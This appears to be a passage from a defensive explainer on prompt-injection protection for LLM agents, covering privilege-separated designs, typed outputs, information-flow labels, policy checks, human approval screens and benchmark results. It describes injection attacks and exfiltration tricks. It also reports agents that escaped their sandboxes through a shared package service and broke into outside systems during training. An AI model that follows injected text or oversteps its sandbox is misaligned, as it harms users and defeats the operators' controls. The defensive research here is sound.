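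A plan that specifies only which tools to use protects even less. Suppose a file assistant commits to using only a find command and a move command. Instructions in a hostile file could still cause the model to use those commands to find sensitive documents and move them to a public network drive.

In code-then-execute, the model writes a full program instead of a list. The program can contain loops and conditions, and it can call quarantined models to read untrusted text. This makes the agent more flexible, but the calendar entry can still alter the email. A program can also analyse a database without any model reading the contents, so injections in the data can't reach a model. But the agent then can't look at the results and decide whether they answer the question.

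### Limiting how far one text can spread

Map-reduce gives every document its own quarantined model. If an agent has to send this month's invoices to the accounts department, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. Code collects the matching files, and another model, which sees none of their contents, writes and sends the email. An attacker can still get a hostile file sent to the accounts department by passing it off as an invoice, but the file cannot make the agent open other files or choose a different recipient.

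The same arrangement would help an employer that uses a model to screen résumés. A line hidden in one résumé could still falsely raise that applicant's score, but it could not lower anyone else's, because no other résumé is in the same context window.

Context minimisation deals with hostile text in the user's own request. In one example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds instructions to offer a large discount. The model first turns the request into a database query. The code then removes the request from the context window, and the model writes its reply from the query's results. The customer can still influence the query, but the instructions to offer a discount are no longer in the context window when the model writes the quote.

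Removing the request is not always enough. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a medical chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms, consults a database or a doctor, and explains the answer. If the summary stays in the context window, it may still contain an injection from the patient's message. The developer can remove the summary too, or have the model record the symptoms in fixed fields that don't allow free text.

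### Trees and states

Applications with many functions need a way to choose among them. In Brauchler's orchestration tree, the root model reads the user's request and a list of the specialised models it recently used, but never their output. It passes the request to a leaf, a model with one job and only the tools for that job. A leaf that reads public reviews must not also be able to change a customer's profile.

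Sometimes the root lacks the information to choose a leaf. A branch model can then read a service's description, for example, and choose among the leaves below it. Data flows only downwards, so hostile text in that description could send the request to the wrong leaf on the branch but could not reach the root or the rest of the tree. Developers are often tempted to pass one leaf's output to another. Each exception to the downward flow needs its own check, because the receiving leaf may have tools that whoever wrote the text in that output should not control.

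A state machine instead moves one conversation between modes, each with a small set of tools. When a customer asks about the weather, the application enters a mode that can fetch a forecast but cannot open payroll records. Brauchler gives three ways to keep untrusted data from abusing the changes of mode:

- Only the user's words can change the mode, and the code hides all fetched data from the model that makes the change.
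- Fetched data may change the mode, but a mode with sensitive tools starts without any earlier output and does nothing until the user gives new input.
- Each mode contains its own orchestration tree.

Under the middle option, a hostile review could switch the shop into its purchasing mode. The customer would see an unexpected purchase screen, but nothing would be bought unless they went ahead. State machines suit an IT help desk better than an open-ended assistant, because users don't know which modes exist and may get stuck in one that cannot help them.

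### The shopping assistant, redesigned

The web shop can combine several of these ideas. Its privileged model may request a review summary, a product suggestion, a purchase or an account deletion. The quarantined model has no tools and starts each job with an empty history. Brauchler's slides follow a similar conversation about a raincoat. Here the shop sells 100 kettles, and the customer is looking at number 12:

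| What the customer does | Privileged model sees | Quarantined model sees | What the code does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether kettle 12 is any good | Developer's instructions, tool descriptions, the question | Reviews of kettle 12, the question | Shows the summary to the customer as plain text and puts a placeholder in the privileged model's history |
| Asks for a quieter one | The same history, the placeholder, the new question | Descriptions and reviews of all 100 kettles, the new question | Checks that the answer is a number on the list, gives the privileged model "kettle 41", and shows the customer its name and price |
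| Asks to buy that one | The same history, "kettle 41", the request to buy | Nothing | Turns the model's call to buy kettle 41 into a confirmation screen |
| Presses the confirmation button | Nothing new | Nothing | Charges the card for kettle 41 |

The privileged model needs the number to work out what "that one" means, but it doesn't need the reviews. It doesn't get the kettle's name either, because a seller wrote the name and could have hidden an instruction in it. The code looks up the name in the shop's database and shows it only to the customer.

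If the reviewer from the first attack tries again, the quarantined model may recommend the coffee machine instead of writing a summary. The customer would see a strange answer, but the privileged model would receive only the placeholder. When the customer asks for a quieter kettle, the reviewer may get the quarantined model to choose a worse one, but it cannot choose the coffee machine because the list contains only kettles. The summary should load no images and contain no links, since the reviewer may have caused the quarantined model to add them.

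The customer confirms the purchase on a screen showing the product, price, card and delivery address. The code builds this screen from the shop's own records, and no model writes any part of it. The button should approve only that exact purchase. Dongol gives the example of an agent whose user approves the next email it sends. If the approval covers any email, a manipulated model can use it to send private data before the planned reply goes out. Limiting the approval to the exact reply prevents this, because the code then refuses a message with different contents.

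People who see many confirmation screens stop reading them, so the redesigned shop shows one only before a purchase or a deletion. The customer has just requested that action and has a reason to read the screen.

### Why the code must check the type

Brauchler requires fixed code to define and check what the quarantined model may pass on, and rules out using another language model for the check. Telling the quarantined model to answer with a product number would not be enough, because a hostile review could make it answer with a sentence instead. If the code passed that sentence on, the reviewer's words would reach the model with the buying tool.

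The amount of information in a choice among 100 kettles is at most

$$\log_2 100 \approx 6.6 \text{ bits}$$

The same calculation gives an upper limit for other kinds of answer:

| Answer that crosses to the privileged model | Most information it can carry |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit |
| One of 100 kettles | 6.6 bits |
| Two scores, each from 0 to 10 | 6.9 bits |
| A list of ten kettles, repeats allowed | 66 bits |
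| 100 characters of ordinary English text | about 657 bits |

The last figure assumes 95 possible characters. An answer of 6.6 bits can mislead the privileged model about which kettle is quiet, but it cannot contain an instruction to delete the account. The options must also be safe. If the list contained the sellers' product names instead of numbers, a seller could put that instruction in a name and get the quarantined model to select it.

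*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a general method. The quarantined model may pass on only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list the developer has vetted. The method also limits the length of any list of such values, because an attacker could otherwise encode a message in it. A single number can hold a message too. A whole number with 300 digits has room for more than 120 characters of text, so the code should check the range as well as the type.

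In their own shopping agent, the quarantined model reads each review and scores it from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and on how relevant it is. The privileged model receives the median of each score and the number of reviews. One hostile review among many can barely move a median, and an attacker would need to write about half the reviews to control it. But the privileged model still reads the rest of the product page. This is safe only if the shop trusts whoever wrote the description, which a marketplace with outside sellers should not do.

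A small answer can also leak private information. Dongol describes a program that sends an attacker a 1 or a 0, depending on the quarantined model's answer. Neither digit is secret, so a check on the message finds nothing wrong. But if the quarantined model has also read the user's private notes, a hostile email can make its answer depend on them, and the attacker learns one bit about the notes. In the shop, a quarantined model that could see the customer's address might encode part of it in its choice of kettle, and the seller who received the order could then learn up to 6.6 bits about the address. The redesigned assistant prevents this by giving the quarantined model no account data.

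### If hostile text reaches the planner

All of these designs depend on keeping untrusted data out of one context window. Brauchler warns that an attacker who can write to the orchestrator's input can use every function the orchestrator controls. The system is then about as exposed as the single-model design it replaced.

Hostile text could reach the privileged model through a seller's product name, an error message or a feature that a new developer adds two years later. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because he feared such mistakes. He expected the design to make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single leak of untrusted text to the privileged model would waste that effort.

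Even so, an attacker now needs a mistake in the code, whereas the original shop was designed to send every review to the model with the buying tool. If one function builds the privileged model's entire context window, developers can test it for such mistakes and have it reject any input without a known source. The confirmation screen limits the damage from a leak they miss, because a manipulated privileged model still cannot complete a purchase alone.

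If the customer pastes in hostile text, Willison's design sends it straight to the privileged model, so testing the code does not help. The shop could provide a separate box for pasted text and send its contents to the quarantined model, though some customers would ignore the box.

The user can also be tricked into carrying private data out of the system. Willison imagines a quarantined model that scrambles private text, then tells the user to paste it into a certain website to see a funny picture of a monkey. Blocking links would not stop this. He is generally sceptical of using AI to catch injections, but he thinks a model that warns users about such requests might help, since an unnecessary warning does little harm.

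### Tasks whose next step depends on the text

Some tasks don't fit a plan made in advance. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, point out that a missing software component or an outdated interface can break a fixed plan even without an attacker. An agent repairing a program cannot know in advance which files it will need to read or change. They conclude that general-purpose agents must be able to revise their plans. They also warn that tests can hide the problem, because only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo require a new plan or new permissions.

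The objection is weaker for many products. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that untrusted data should determine which actions an email and calendar assistant takes, or their order. Other tasks need only a small fact from the text. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, an agent has to notify a manager if any budget in a set of emails exceeds $1,000. A quarantined model can read the emails and answer yes or no, and the privileged model can act on that answer without reading them.

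An agent repairing software needs more than one fact from the bug report, which explains what is wrong but may come from a stranger. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) found in *Twin Agent* that an agent fixed no bugs when its privileged half received nothing from the half that had read the report. Three groups have tried to let some information through.

Jacob and colleagues have the quarantined model turn the bug report into typed values for the kind of bug, the likely size of the repair, and the file and line numbers of suspicious code. A planner that has never seen the report uses these values to write three repair plans. A judge that has read the report returns only the number of the best plan, and the privileged model carries it out. An attacker can still use the report to point to the wrong lines or get a poor plan chosen, but cannot dictate the repair. The method fixes fewer bugs than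 an unprotected agent, partly because real reports explain so much in words. Finding a suitable set of values also took a lot of testing.

*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) deals with teams of agents in which some members may be malicious. When a step fails, the agent responsible picks the reason from a fixed list. The planner then receives a prepared description of that failure and a list of the kinds of repair allowed for it, and code checks the revised plan against the user's permissions before it runs. In one example, a malicious coding agent that can report failures in free text gets the planner to run a planted script. With Kaer, the agent can report only a type of failure, and the planner chooses the repair. The basic version does not check agents' work, so an agent can still falsely report success. Most of the successful attacks used unverified output.

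Hu and colleagues let one agent send short free-text hints to another. The first agent reads everything, follows the other's progress and suggests its next step, in up to 100 characters in the bug-fixing tests. The second agent can run commands but reads only the hints and other material that the designers count as trusted. The design relies on the observation that injections tend to succeed against the strongest recent models only when they are long, and a detector also screens each hint. It preserves much more of the agent's usefulness than passing no text does, but an attack tailored to the design still succeeded in 4.7% of tasks, and there is no formal guarantee. Under the least-trusted-input rule, an agent that reads the hints deserves no more trust than the stranger who wrote the bug report, so other code still has to limit which commands the agent may run.

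## How can ordinary code limit what a model does after reading untrusted data?

An agent that repairs software from a stranger's bug report may request almost any command. A policy check is ordinary code that applies fixed rules to allow or block each request before it takes effect. The result for a given request is the same, however persuasive the text that led the model to make it. Developers can add a policy check to a split design, in case hostile text reaches the privileged model, or to a single model that reads everything.

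### Three old requirements

Security engineers call this code a reference monitor, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies three long-standing requirements to it. The monitor must check every action before it takes effect. The program it restricts must be unable to change the monitor or its rules. The monitor must also be small enough for people to verify.

The same paper describes an incident at OpenAI in which agents got around a check. During internal training and evaluation, OpenAI ran agents in separate sandboxes with some of the models' own safeguards switched off. The sandboxes blocked direct connections to the internet, but the agents shared a service that supplied software packages, and nothing checked the requests it made on their behalf. They used it to send requests to outside servers and to communicate with each other. While pursuing their assigned tasks, and without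 direction from an outside attacker, they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. Containment had come to depend on a general-purpose service, and such programs are hard to verify.

A check can have several parts, such as one for tool calls and one for network traffic, as long as every action goes through at least one of them. The model must also be unable to tamper with the check. For example, a programming agent that could edit the list of commands it is allowed to run could add any command to it.

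### Withdrawing tools

The simplest policy is to remove tools as less trusted text enters the context window. An application sends the model a list of tools with every request, so its code can send a shorter list the next time. Brauchler calls this dynamic capability shifting, and his slides illustrate it with tools that reboot a server, buy a product and summarise a profile. A model that has read only the developer's text could have all three. The code should remove the reboot tool when a customer's message enters the context, because customers may not reboot servers, and should remove the buying tool as well when a stranger's text enters. The code must also refuse calls to removed tools, since the model can still write their names.

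NCC Group considers this a primary control and not just an extra layer, but it is crude. After reading one untrusted sentence, the model loses every important tool, even for actions that the sentence could not have affected. As with the shopping assistant's trust levels, the control blocks even an honest order until the stranger's text, and everything the model wrote after reading it, has left the context window.

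### Labels on each value

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels individual values as well as the whole context window. Each label has an integrity part, which is T for trusted or U for untrusted, and a confidentiality part, which is the set of people who may read the value.

When a value derives from two others, x and y, the code combines their labels:

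$$(I_x, S_x) \sqcup (I_y, S_y) = (I_x \sqcup I_y,\; S_x \cap S_y), \qquad T \sqcup U = U$$

When a system combines two sources, the result is untrusted if either source is untrusted, and only people who may read both sources may read it. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read x, and Ben, Cara and Dan may read y, then only Ben and Cara may read a text made from both. A model's output gets the combined label of everything in its context window, because the system cannot tell exactly which parts influenced the output. The rule for trust works like Biba's low-water mark policy for integrity.

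Before a tool call runs, the code can apply two tests:

- **Trusted action:** the decision to call the tool has integrity T, and so do its inputs. A looser version exempts some inputs, such as the body of a message.
- **Permitted flow:** if the call sends a value with readers S to recipients R, then R ⊆ S, so nobody receives data they may not read.

Before a tool sends data, code can test whether the request is trusted and whether the recipients can already read the data. A company can require both tests to pass, or accept either. If either is enough, a user can send a document to someone outside its list of readers, because the user's own request is trusted. An injected request can send data only to people who could already read it.

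Suppose Alice asks an assistant to summarise her three latest emails and send the summary to her manager, Bob. Both are allowed to read all three emails. Her employer requires messages to pass both tests but allows the body to be untrusted. A simple agent fails at this task even without an attack. The emails put strangers' words in its context window, which lowers the window's label to U. The call to send the message is then also labelled U, so the code refuses it.

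FIDES avoids this by storing the emails in a variable, as in Willison's dual-model design. Its planner is the privileged model:

| Step | Label of the result | Planner's window afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's request arrives | trusted, public | trusted |
| Planner calls `read_emails(3)`, and the code stores the result as `#emails` | untrusted, readable by Alice and Bob | trusted |
| Planner has a quarantined model summarise `#emails`, and the code stores the result as `#summary` | untrusted, readable by Alice and Bob | trusted |
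| Planner calls `send_message(to=Bob, message=#summary)` | call and recipient trusted, body untrusted, Bob among the readers: allowed | trusted |

The emails never enter the planner's context window, so they cannot lower its label. If Bob had no right to read one of the emails, the permitted-flow test would have blocked the message.

Willison's design hides every result from the planner, but FIDES hides only values whose labels would worsen the label on the planner's context window. For example, the planner could still read a sender's address that the mail server had authenticated, but it would see variables in place of the subject and body.

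Sometimes the planner needs information from a variable to choose its next step, such as whether an email requests a meeting when Alice wants a calendar event for each request. The planner can read the variable, which lowers its context window's label to U (untrusted), or it can get a yes or no from the quarantined model. FIDES records each answer's type in its label, so a policy can allow an untrusted yes or no but block an untrusted sentence. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model copies the date, time and guests into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading.

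The protection depends on how strict the policy is. In their tests, Costa and colleagues let the agent send money whenever the call was trusted, regardless of the labels on its inputs. Under that rule, a planner that Alice had asked to pay a bill could pass on an account number from a stranger's invoice without reading it, and the payment would go through. The labels must also be correct when data arrives. FIDES infers an email's readers from the addresses on it, but someone may have shared the email more widely.

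FIDES tracks data that the agent copies, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If an agent books a clinic only when a private message mentions an illness, anyone who sees the booking learns something about the message. To prevent this, the code would essentially have to forbid every publicly visible action once the agent had read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

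### When everything ends up untrusted

In a long task, most values eventually derive from something a stranger wrote, so the labels no longer distinguish one value from another. Researchers call this label explosion. When Costa and colleagues added policy checks to an agent that hid nothing in variables, its completion rate without any attack fell from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on tasks in the workplace chat program Slack.

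Storing untrusted text in variables postpones the problem by keeping the text out of the planner's context window. Another approach is to work out which inputs affected an answer. Costa and colleagues describe a method that estimates which messages mattered and has the model answer again from those alone, so that the new answer can have a better label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests, as a direction for research, removing an input and measuring whether the agent's actions change.

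Designers can also deliberately upgrade data to trusted, which is called endorsement. The counterpart for secrets, declassification, permits a specified release of private data. An agent might endorse a software maker's documentation if it has a valid digital signature. But a signature only establishes who wrote the text, which could still be unsafe, so a policy still has to authorise the upgrade. Costa and colleagues mention endorsing a document once an injection detector has cleared it. The document's label would then be only as reliable as the detector, and they warn that this kind of upgrade can weaken the guarantee.

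A person can authorise the upgrade instead, but asking interrupts them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, an extension of FIDES that tries to interrupt the user as rarely as possible. FIDES doesn't give its planner the policy it has to satisfy, so the planner sometimes opens a variable unnecessarily, and the policy then blocks its next call. Prudentia gives the planner the rules for each tool and the label of its window. Before opening a variable, the planner has to explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it expects to make afterwards. It then either accepts the lower label or asks the user to endorse the contents.

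In one example, an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each needing an important tool call. If the user endorses the email once, the agent carries out all ten calls without the user having to approve each one.

Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals different agents needed for the AgentDojo tasks they completed, assuming the user always agreed. With o3-mini, an agent that asked before every important call needed 48.2 approvals on average for the whole set. Adding labels reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES reduced it to 18.8. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8, although Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

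This count treats an endorsement and an approval as equal, but a mistaken endorsement can do more damage. Suppose the email contains an eleventh item in white text on a white background. A user who endorses the email lets that item through too, whereas a user who approves each call would at least see an eleventh request. Prudentia requires the user to approve each release of private data separately, because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation.

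### Binding a call to the user's session

Labels record where a value came from. The application must also check whether the user is allowed to perform the requested action on the account, regardless of what the model has read.

Some developers give the model's functions broad permissions and check the user's rights after the model calls one. NCC Group warns that this tends to fail open. If a developer forgets the check for one function, it still works normally for everyone, so nobody notices that it is unprotected. NCC Group recommends attaching the user's own session token, the credential that the web page already uses, to every call. This fails closed, because the server refuses any call without a valid token.

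Brauchler describes two ways for ordinary code to limit what a model does. In pinning, the server's code attaches the user's authorisation to the model's call. In proxying, the call goes through the user's own session, so it is subject to the same checks as a click on the web page.

The model doesn't need the token or the identity of the account. If the token were in the context window, a hostile review might get the model to reveal it. If the web shop's deletion tool had a field for the customer number, a review could get the model to enter someone else's. The tool should therefore take no inputs, and the code should look up the customer from the session. A reviewer then can't get other customers' accounts deleted, but the customer reading the reviews could still lose their own.

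### A payout to an unknown account

Some inputs have to come from the model, such as the amount of a refund the user has asked for. ScopeGate, the policy check with which Mellafe Zuvic stopped the redirected payout, examines such values. The manipulated call named the account `acct_ATTACKER_999`, but the operator's policy lists only one verified account, `acct_MERCHANT_001`. ScopeGate applies its rules in order and stops at the first refusal:

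1. **Scope.** The policy must list the tool. It lists the payout tool, so the call continues. A misspelled or newly discovered tool would fail here.
2. **Authorisation.** Each restricted input must be on its list of permitted values. The attacker's account is not, so ScopeGate refuses the call and the tool never runs.
3. **Money.** For a payment or refund, the amount must be a finite number between zero and a fixed ceiling.
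4. **Idempotency.** For tools whose effect should happen only once, the application must supply a key that identifies the request, so that a repeat can be recognised.
5. **Default refusal.** A call runs only if it has passed every applicable rule. An error inside the check also counts as a refusal.

Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 prepared ways around these rules, including look-alike letters, invisible characters, altered tool names and odd amounts. The final version refused them all, but the tests had shown that an earlier version accepted NaN ("not a number") as an amount. A rule that refuses amounts above the ceiling lets NaN through, because the comparison "NaN is greater than the ceiling" is false. The corrected rule requires a finite number within the range, which excludes NaN.

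In an adaptive test, the model GLM-5.2 attacked ScopeGate for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorised requests. Nine other attempts were malformed, and the remaining two were harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed. In a separate test, it allowed all ten legitimate calls.

These zeros differ from a model's low attack success rate because ScopeGate gives the same answer to the same call every time. Its security depends on whether it has a hole that nobody has found, and the search for one was short, with one author's list and 40 rounds with one attacking model. The tests also used a mock payment system and covered only the tools that the policy governs.

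Even a flawless version would allow some harm. The ceiling applies to each call, so many small refunds could add up to a large loss. Somebody must also list the right answers in advance. That is easy for a merchant with one payout account, but a shop cannot list the products a particular customer will want. The coffee machine is in the catalogue and probably costs less than the ceiling, so ScopeGate would let through the reviewer's order, which only the customer knows is wrong.

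### Asking a person

A user can judge an action only if they see what will run. In one of Brauchler's slides, a user approves what looks like a friend request while the model calls a tool that transfers money. As in the redesigned shop, ordinary code should write the approval prompt, and it should ask again if any input changes before the call runs.

An accurate description of an action can leave out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. An injected instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all ordinary, and the person cannot tell from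 the request that the file contains the forbidden rows.

The team asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The inputs, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
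| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the last row, the reviewer saw a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and was about to go to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from adding facts, and the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

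The record behind that screen tracks which files each file came from, much as FIDES tracks labels. When Hossain and colleagues used it to block actions automatically, the share of unsafe effects that went ahead fell from 43.3% to 5.0% with one agent. If someone has written down a rule such as "summary totals only", code can enforce it more easily than a person checking by eye.

The volunteers judged only twelve requests, but people who work with agents may see hundreds, nearly all harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures to support the company's view that people review such requests poorly. Users approve 97% of them, which proves little by itself because most commands are safe. So Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands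 overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, which is itself a model, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for a change to its own product. Neither fact easily explains why refusals became rarer as a session went on. People seem to take more care over larger and less frequent questions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, though some of those plans are probably unhelpful rather than dangerous.

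Other evidence suggests that users often consent carelessly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files. Approving `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine but allows whatever code the script contains to run. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. An application that relaxes its checks after many approvals could therefore be doing so because the user was not paying attention.

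### Who writes the policy?

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether users protect themselves better by setting rules in advance than by answering each request as it arrives. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants approved or refused each action individually. Others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

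The people who wrote rules blocked 39.6% of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% for those who judged every action. The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions as the actions came up, which they had meant to avoid. They approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in their group. For private data, "never" would have blocked every unrequested action without hindering the task, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. Yan's participants had no real money or data at stake, and they could not know which cases their rules would cover.

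Programmers often write rules that are too permissive. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission request. According to Anthropic, many of these rules were so broad that they effectively allowed any command.

The company that runs the application is usually better placed to set the outer limits, such as which payout accounts are verified and how large a refund can be. Mellafe Zuvic adds a condition that no part of the policy may come from a model's output, directly or indirectly, even if the model produced it long before the agent ran. Otherwise, the text that corrupts a request can also corrupt the rule for judging it. Suppose a company has a model read suppliers' emails and add their account numbers to the verified list. If ScopeGate refuses an attacker's account, the attacker can email the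 company, wait for the model to add the account, and try again. The banking agent whose policy came from a compacted summary failed in the same way.

Mellafe Zuvic's condition also excludes a model that has read only the user's request. Such a model has read nothing from the attacker, and it could tailor the rules to the task far more closely than a company can in advance. But it can misunderstand the request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that ordinary language is ambiguous, and that nobody has a reliable way to prove that a set of formal rules matches a request.

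A developer can contain such mistakes by letting the model only remove permissions. If $P_{\text{company}}$ is the set of actions that the company allows and $P_{\text{task}}$ is the set that the model considers necessary for the task, the check permits

$$P = P_{\text{company}} \cap P_{\text{task}}$$

A model that misreads the request may block useful work or leave a needless permission in place, but it cannot permit anything that the company forbids. The code must obtain $P_{\text{task}}$ before any untrusted data arrives and not let the model expand it afterwards. If the shopping assistant could revise the set after reading the reviews, an attacker could use a review to make it restore the buying tool for a customer who had only asked whether the kettle was any good.

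## What do tests of the redesigned systems show?

Most of the evidence about split designs and policy checks comes from one benchmark, AgentDojo. It gives an agent tasks in simulated applications where an attacker has tampered with some of the data, and separately scores whether the agent completed its tasks and whether the attacker succeeded.

### How AgentDojo works

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four environments:

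| Environment | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Example of a user task | Example of an attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | Count today's appointments | Email a security code to the attacker |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | Invite a colleague whose address is on her website | Send a phishing link to Alice |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | Book the cheapest top-rated hotel in London | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
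| Banking | 16 | 9 | Pay the bill in a file | Send as much money as possible to the attacker |

The 629 security cases pair every user task with every attacker's goal in the same environment. The injected text appears where a stranger could have written it, such as the body of an email. In the standard attack, the text is written as if it came from the user and tells the agent that it must carry out the attacker's task before the user's.

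After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated world to see, for example, whether the money moved. The team avoided using a model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. AgentDojo reports three scores:

- the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks;
- the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects;
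- the attack success rate.

An agent that refuses every request would have a perfect attack success rate of zero, so that figure means little without the other two.

### How a fixed attack can flatter a defence

Debenedetti and colleagues wanted AgentDojo to keep changing, because it is very easy to build a defence that stops any one attack. They expected other researchers to add attacks designed for each new defence, but most teams instead used the attacks that came with it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, found that 14 of 37 papers on attacks used automated search to write the attack text, while tests of defences still relied mainly on hand-written templates.

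A defence can also get credit for attacks the model would have resisted on its own. In July 2026, *aiAuthZ* (2026) tried the standard attack on two current models in 20 banking cases. The attack never succeeded, even without a defence, so the paper's own policy check could not lower its success rate. The check blocked seven calls that would have served the attacker, but it also cut the share of tasks completed from 100% to 80% by refusing a legitimate first payment to a new payee.

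### The reported results

For AgentDojo, according to *Progent* (2025), Progent's developers added general rules that always allow harmless read-only tools, and they let its policy-writing model update the list of permitted calls as the task went on. CaMeL has its privileged model write a Python program from the user's request, and an interpreter checks each tool call as the program runs. The figures for Progent and CaMeL in this table are those that Narisetty and colleagues cite:

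| System, date and model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, 2025, GPT-4o writing the policies | not given | not given | from 39.9% to 1.0% |
| CaMeL, 2025, o3 | 84% | 77% | none of the kind it is meant to stop |
| FIDES, 2025, GPT-4o | 84% | 50% | from 152 cases to none |

CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. The rows are not a ranking of the systems, because each team chose its own model and policies. The FIDES percentages are averages over the four environments.

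Costa and colleagues found that hiding text in variables did not by itself stop every attack on FIDES. With the policy checks off, 21 attacks still succeeded, because the planner could open a variable and follow the text inside. With the checks on, AgentDojo counted three successes, which the team dismissed after reading the logs, leaving zero. Across all the systems they tested, they excluded cases where code had blocked the call, where the policy allowed the action, or where the attack had changed only the wording of a text. Because of the last two exclusions, the zero depends partly on how the team defined a successful attack, since a misleading text can still do harm.

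Much of the drop from 84% to 50% was intended. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and do what it says, and FIDES does not let a file's author direct a payment. Using a stronger planner raised FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks from 41% with GPT-4o to 68% with OpenAI's o1.

Kolluri and colleagues object to the comparison itself. They count the tool calls in a run that the policy could not approve, v(τ), and define a completion rate for a user willing to answer at most k questions per task:

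$$\mathrm{TCR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\,\big|\{\, i : \text{task } i \text{ completed and } v(\tau_i) \le k \,\}\big|$$

The published figures for such systems set k, the number of calls a person may approve, to zero, so every doubtful call fails. The undefended agent's figure sets no limit on k, as though a person had checked and approved every call. The objection that this comparison is unfair is reasonable for a company that would otherwise ask a person to approve each payment. It is weaker for a company that would have run the agent unsupervised, because its users would lose tasks that the undefended agent would have completed.

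### An adaptive test of Progent

The twelve defences that adaptive attackers broke in 2025 relied on prompts, training or detectors, and none was a redesigned system. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe tested Progent against an attack designed for it.

The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that also wrote Progent's policies. The test paired the first eight user tasks from each of three environments with every attacker goal, and the whole test ran three times. It left out the travel environment because the small model kept getting stuck in long loops.

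The adaptive attack targeted the model inside Progent. That model can add to the list of permitted calls after reading a tool's results, so the injected text described the attacker's action as harmless, necessary and already authorised.

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
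| Attack success, workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Mean share of tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, probably because its gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey. The low figure may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. The workspace results don't show whether Progent works, since the small model ignored those injections even without it. The comparison also covered only 16 user tasks, and Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

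Progent's developers had reported similar success rates, about 0.5% to 4.2%, for their own adaptive attacks with GPT-4o. The two results agree, but a test of one weak model with one attack template shows only that this trick failed. Narisetty and colleagues did not try attacks that use a model's internal calculations, or attacks that stay within the calls a policy already permits. LaunchSafe also builds products on this kind of defence.

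### A larger adaptive test

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences with five models on 389 cases from the banking, Slack and travel environments. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the attack texts, using data on how often each earlier text succeeded but no information about which defence it faces. It rewrites its more successful texts, as the search attack used by Nasr and colleagues did, and repeats this for six rounds.

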